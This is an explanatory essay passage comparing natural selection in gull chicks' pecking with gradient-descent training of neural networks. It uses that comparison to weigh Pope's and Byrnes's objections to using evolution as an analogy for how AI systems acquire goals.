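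- W̄ is the population's mean fitness, and ln W̄ is its natural logarithm.
- ∇ stands for the gradient, a list with one slope for each trait. Each slope gives how fast ln W̄ would rise if that average trait rose slightly.
- G is a table of the heritable variation in each trait and of how far the traits vary together.

Gradient descent, the usual way of training a neural network, changes the network's parameters by:

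Δθ = −η ∇L(θ)

- θ is the list of parameters, or weights, and Δθ is the change in them at one step.
- L is the loss, a number that measures how badly the network is doing. The minus sign is there because training lowers the loss, whereas selection tends to raise fitness.
- η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps.

Suppose that the hatchlings in a colony peck at red 30 times a minute on average, with a variance of 64, of which 16 is heritable. Weighted by number of offspring, the birds that go on to breed averaged 34 pecks as hatchlings. The breeder's equation, which *Novel models of trait evolution via an expansion of Lande's fitness function* (2026) connects to Lande's, multiplies the difference between the two averages by the heritable share of the variance, so the average rises by (16/64) × (34 − 30) = 1 peck a minute. Lande's equation gives the same result by multiplying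 the heritable variance by the slope of ln W̄. For a normally distributed trait, that slope is the difference divided by the total variance, 4/64 = 0.0625, and 16 × 0.0625 = 1.

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, describes both selection and gradient descent as a force multiplied by a metric. The force is the slope of performance, and the metric sets how far a given slope moves each trait or weight. In gradient descent the metric is the learning rate, which is the same for every weight. In selection it is the heritable variation present in the population.

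*Geometric framework for biological evolution* (2026) derives Lande's equation by assuming that offspring resemble their parents on average, an assumption gradient descent does not need. If parents also passed on what they had learned, the equation would need another term.

Evolution strategies train a neural network by trying many random variations of its weights and shifting the average towards the variants that score best. Ridenhour shows that, for a large sample, the average moves as Lande's equation describes, with the spread of the variants in place of G. He also proves that steps too large for the curvature of a peak can overshoot it, so that the average swings back and forth or moves away. In the usual model of selection towards an optimum, heritable variation is never large enough to cause this, but a programmer can easily set a learning rate that does.

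### When the cue never appears without the target

A small calculation shows what the two rules do with a cue and a target that always occur together. Suppose that a chick's urge to peck, y, depends on two detectors:

y = a·c + b·t

Here c is 1 when something red is in view and 0 otherwise, and t is 1 when the chick recognises a parent by other signs, such as its voice. The numbers a and b measure how strongly each detector drives the peck. The best response to a parent is y = 1, and the payoff is −½(1 − y)². This payoff is the negative of the loss for a network and ln W̄ for a population.

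In the colony, c and t are both 1 when a parent is present and both 0 when it is not. The slope of the payoff is then 1 − a − b for both the red detector and the parent detector. If a network starts with a = b = 0 and has a learning rate of 0.1, a and b both rise to 0.1, then to 0.18, and eventually settle at 0.5. In a population where the two responses vary independently, each with a heritable variance of 0.1, the averages of a and b go through the same values, with one generation for each learning step.

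| Process | Response to a red stick (a) | Response to a parent without the red patch (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from a = 0, b = 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gradient descent from a = 0.4, b = 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Selection from a = 0, b = 0, with equal variation in both responses | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Selection from a = 0, b = 0, with three times as much variation in the response to red | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Selection from a = 0, b = 0, with variation only in the response to red | 1 | 0 |

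In every row a + b = 1, so all five chicks respond perfectly to an ordinary parent and earn the same payoff. Relying on the parent detector therefore brings no advantage over relying on the red one. The split between them depends on the starting point and on how easily each response can change. Similarly, a network comes to rely more on a cue that produces a stronger signal. If the red detector gave 2 instead of 1, it would end up supplying four fifths of the response.

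The numbers record what the response depends on, not what the chick wants, so they do not decide between the readings.

Suppose that one encounter in ten is with a red stick, for which the best response is 0. Both rules then move towards a = 0 and b = 1. From an even split, at the same step size as before, the response to a stick halves in about 140 steps, which include about 14 encounters with sticks. Langosco and colleagues used the same remedy successfully when they moved the coin in 2 per cent of training levels. A small network can complete 140 steps in less than a second, but 140 generations of gulls would take many centuries because gulls take several years to start breeding.

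### One result per life

The calculation gave both processes the exact slope of the payoff, but real selection acts on much less information. A chick may peck thousands of times before it leaves the nest, but all those pecks contribute to one result, the number of offspring it eventually has, which also depends on its luck with storms, foxes and mates.

Gradient learning computes an error for every example and divides it among the weights. Suppose a network with a = b = 0.5 responds to a red stick with 0.5 when it should have responded with 0. The parent detector was off, so the error changes only a, which falls to 0.45 at a learning rate of 0.1. With a learning rate of 1, it would fall to 0 after this one failure. If a chick starved because it pecked at sticks, all its genes would be lost with it, including any that helped it recognise its parents. Selection can separate harmful genes from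 helpful ones only because chicks differ genetically, so that over many families the harmful ones turn up more often among the chicks that died.

The conditions that determine fitness also vary between generations. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) treats this variation as the counterpart of the noise in stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a random batch of examples. In both cases the errors tend to average out, but a population gets only one batch per generation.

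Selection also needs heritable variation. According to *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection* (2019), selection stops once every member of the population has the same traits. Frank adds that strong selection uses up variation, which mutation can take a long time to restore. In the last row of the table, recognising parents would have been just as useful as responding to red, but selection could not strengthen it because no chick did it more than any other. The same reasoning may explain why people do not want to maximise their genetic fitness. If no ancestral human had a concept of genetic fitness, selection could not have favoured humans who cared about it.

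Even when variation exists, its effect may be too small for selection to act on reliably. In a finite population, gene variants also become more or less common by chance, a process called genetic drift. Drift outweighs selection when a variant changes fitness by less than roughly 1/(2N), where N is the *effective population size*. This is the size of an idealised population that would drift as much as the real one, and it is usually smaller than the number of animals. For an N of 10,000, the threshold is 0.00005. If one chick in 100,000 died because it wasted its pecks on red things that were not bills, a variant that prevented this would raise fitness by about 0.00001. That is a fifth of the threshold, so the variant would spread or disappear mostly by chance. A network trained on data with one misleading example in 100,000 would still get a full-sized correction from that example. Training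 has random noise too, but it has no fixed threshold of this kind.

A last difference is that gradient descent adjusts the weights that produce the behaviour, whereas selection changes genes, which affect behaviour by influencing how a brain grows. Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, notes that the human genome holds less than a gigabyte, while the neocortex alone has more than 100 trillion synapses. He later acknowledged that the number of synapses is a poor measure of how much a brain stores, but he still thinks that nearly everything people know must come from learning.

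The genome's small size is a reason to expect an innate detector to be crude. Making a chick peck at red, thin, moving things probably takes much less genetic information than making it recognise a gull from any angle. The same limit applies to Hubinger and colleagues' example of the stubbed toe, since a dislike of pain takes little to specify, whereas a desire to spread one's DNA would have required a built-in model of DNA. A small genome therefore makes a simple cue likely, but it does not favour the cue reading, because a chick that seeks food would also need a simple way to find it.

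### Where learning takes over

Hailman reported in 1967 that laughing gull chicks' pecking becomes more precise with experience. Soon after the first pecks, therefore, learning begins to change the response that selection provided.

Frank describes how the two processes can work together. In what he calls *nonheritable learning*, genes set an individual's starting point and learning improves on it. The individual's success depends on where it ends up, but it passes on only the starting point. His example is a simplified version of a simulation by Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan. Each creature inherits a string of 20 binary digits, and only one string scores well. A random string has about a one-in-a-million chance of being the right one. All the others score equally badly, so selection alone cannot favor strings that are closer to it.

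In the simulation, each creature then gets a learning period in which its digits change at random, and it scores well if it hits the right string along the way. Creatures that start close to the right string hit it more often and leave more offspring, which inherit the original string and not the learned one. Only the exact string scores well, but learning raises the average score of creatures that start near it, so selection can move the population toward it gradually.

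If gull chicks work like this, selection acted on the first peck together with what chicks learned afterward. A crude trigger would then be good enough if it got the chick through its first meals, and might be nearly as good as a precise one. This account fits well with Miller and Conover's suggestion that pecking helps a chick learn what its food source looks like.

### Evolution as training or as designer

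The gull can therefore be compared with a trained network in two ways. The *evolution-as-training* mapping, which Hubinger and colleagues use, matches selection to gradient descent, the colony to the training examples, and the innate peck to the resulting policy.

On the *evolution-as-designer* mapping, selection corresponds to the engineers who write a learning program, and training begins at hatching. In the version Byrnes prefers, which he calls "genome = code", the genome corresponds to the program's source code, learning within a lifetime to running the training, and an adult's way of thinking and acting to the trained system. An innate peck could then be either a *starting policy*, which is how the system behaves before it has learned anything, or part of the *reward*, the signal that steers the system toward certain results. Engineers build in both before training starts.

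| Reading | Evolution as training | Evolution as designer |
|---|---|---|
| Target reading | Selection produced a policy that seeks food but has a detector that errs on sticks | The chick has a built-in reward for food and a built-in first guess about where food is, which experience can correct |
| Cue reading | Selection produced a policy with the wrong goal, if the base objective is being fed | The chick has a built-in reward for pecking red things, and it learns to seek whatever brings that reward |
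| Reflex reading | Selection produced a rule that works in the colony and has no goal | The chick has a built-in starting policy and no goal yet |

If evolution is compared to training, a hatchling that wants red things is a case of training gone wrong. If evolution is instead compared to the designer, and learning within a lifetime to training, the same hatchling has barely begun training, so it cannot show how learned goals generalise. If it later learned to press a pedal that showed it a red rod, its learning would be working correctly and the fault would lie in the reward. AI researchers call this *reward misspecification*, which means rewarding something other than what the designers wanted. Sign-tracking may be the closest thing in an animal's lifetime to a goal that goes wrong in training, because a sign-tracking rat's attraction to the lever is learned.

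The mappings also call for different tests. If evolution corresponds to training, experimenters should test naive hatchlings, because later learning would obscure what selection had produced. If evolution corresponds to the designer, they should follow the chick for days after hatching, using the barren rod and the pedal to find out whether its attraction to red is a starting policy or a built-in reward.

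### Pope's and Byrnes's objections

Two writers on AI safety reject the analogy between evolution and AI training as a guide to AI. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) responds to the claim that AI systems will suddenly become much more capable in many areas at once, and that methods for keeping them safe will then fail. People who expect this "sharp left turn" often cite human history, in which abilities grew explosively while evolution hardly changed the brain.

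Pope says the jump happened because almost everything animals learned had been lost when they died, leaving only a slight shift in which genes were common. If a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, one person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates for each step of evolution. Culture let humans pass some of this learning on. Pope estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would still advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

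Evolution starts each learner from nothing, lets it take billions of steps, deletes it, and then makes one small change to the design. AI developers do not train systems this way. Pope argues that to recreate the conditions behind the jump in human capabilities, a developer would have to build an inner learner whose objective left out human values, give it billions of times more optimization than the outer process, and never intervene. He compares drawing lessons about AI from evolution to drawing lessons about car safety from a carmaker whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps.

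Pope also objects to the usual story about human goals, in which evolution trained humans in one environment and modern life then tested them in another. People learn throughout their lives, so growing up today is a new training run on different data. Modern and ancestral humans are therefore like two networks trained separately, rather than one network given different inputs.

This objection is strong for an adult who uses contraception but much weaker for a hatchling. An incubator chick that pecks at a stick within hours of hatching has had very little time to learn. Its response is close to what selection produced, applied to an object its ancestors never met, and Pope says humans are not in that situation. The hatchling's peck therefore fits the evolution-as-training mapping better than human goals do, but only briefly, because at Pope's rate of two updates a second, the chick's brain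 will make about 1.2 million updates in its first week.

Byrnes rejects a three-part forecast of how people will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human-level abilities. In this forecast, an automatic search finds the AGI's algorithm, as evolution found the brain's. The search does most of the design, so the programmers do not understand the result. The algorithm it finds is then the AGI by itself, without further help from the search. Byrnes accepts that any two of these parts could hold together, but not all three.

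One of Byrnes's reasons comes from the history of engineering. People who built flying machines studied birds and aerodynamics instead of breeding machines over many generations, and humans wrote every well-known learning algorithm. He argues that automatic search is best for programs that take little compute to run and are too complicated to write by hand, such as image classifiers. Learning algorithms take a lot of compute to run and rest on fairly simple principles. By this standard, evolutionary search is much better suited to producing a red-patch detector than a whole mind, which is another reason to be careful about drawing conclusions from one to the other.

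Another reason is that one trial might take months or years if each candidate had to learn about the world from scratch. The search would get too little feedback to design anything, and programmers would look at each result and make changes themselves. Byrnes also expects an algorithm found by blind search to run much more slowly than one its programmers understood, because they could not match it to the hardware without understanding it.

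He conceded that the evolution comparison would suit a system that already knew a great deal when the search produced it and could keep extending its knowledge by itself. He doubted that this would happen, because a system that starts out knowing a lot has less need to learn, and training would reward knowledge more easily than the ability to add to it. He gave GPT-3, a language model from 2020, as a partial example. Later language models have moved further in that direction, since they can work through long, unfamiliar problems while their weights stay fixed. This weakens his forecast more than it weakens the evolution-as-designer mapping, which is also a claim about animals.

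### Replies in defence of the comparison

Pope claims in the title that evolution provides no evidence, which seems too strong. If evolution had produced animals that deliberately maximised their genetic fitness, most people would take this as an encouraging sign about training, so the fact that it did not should count a little in the other direction. This argument leaves open how much the evidence counts, and the differences Pope identifies between evolution and training are good reasons to think that it does not count for much.

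A more modest defence separates two uses of the comparison, as a prediction and as an illustration. The prediction is that AI systems will not want what their training rewards, because humans do not want what evolution selected for. The illustration uses evolution as an example of how selecting for one thing can produce something that wants another. Pope's objections weaken the prediction, but the illustration needs only one real example. A gull chick would be such an example only on the cue reading.

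Pope's point about separate training runs can also work against him. If people's goals depend mainly on how they learn during their lives, an AI system's goals will depend on the details of its training. Developers change the data and methods between models, so good results with one model would be limited evidence about its successors.

Treating evolution as the designer does not remove the worry about goals either. Humans have a built-in liking for sweetness, which was useful when sweet things were mostly fruit but now leads them to soft drinks. The reward works as before, but the surroundings have changed. A gull chick with a built-in reward for red things would be in a similar position if it grew up among red sticks. To fix this, a designer would have to change the reward or the surroundings, because better learning would only make the chick better at finding sticks.

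Participants also disagree about whether richer feedback will protect AI systems. A network receives far more error signals than a species does, and some writers conclude that training will fix an AI's goals much more tightly than evolution fixed ours. Others doubt that "be helpful and harmless" is any better defined than a count of grandchildren. The two detectors suggest a further limit. If cue and target always occur together, a million error signals give the learner no more information than ten about which one to follow, so richer feedback helps only if some examples separate the two.

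A later post, *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, objects that evolution has no goals, so humans cannot have failed to adopt them. It allows that the argument could be restated by comparing evolution to a loss function. On this version, humans do not want to minimise evolution's loss, so AI systems will not want to minimise theirs. This version does not treat evolution as a person, but it is still open to the earlier argument that fitness measures the strength of selection and is not its target. The debate continued into January 2026, when a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the dangers of advanced AI, cited Byrnes's post.

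Language models that reason at length before answering have given the evolution-as-training mapping some new support. Such a model may take thousands of steps on one problem and receive a reward only for the final answer, much as an animal gets one reproductive result for a lifetime of actions. Some readers of Pope's post have asked whether this comes close to the conditions he thought no sensible developer would create. One answer is that the model keeps what it learned from previous problems. Another is that training can use the contents of the reasoning, making the steps that led to a correct answer more likely, whereas selection cannot use what an animal saw or did. Even so, a reward that depends only on the answer strengthens every preceding step, including those that did not help, just as a chick that survives can pass on genes that did not help it survive.
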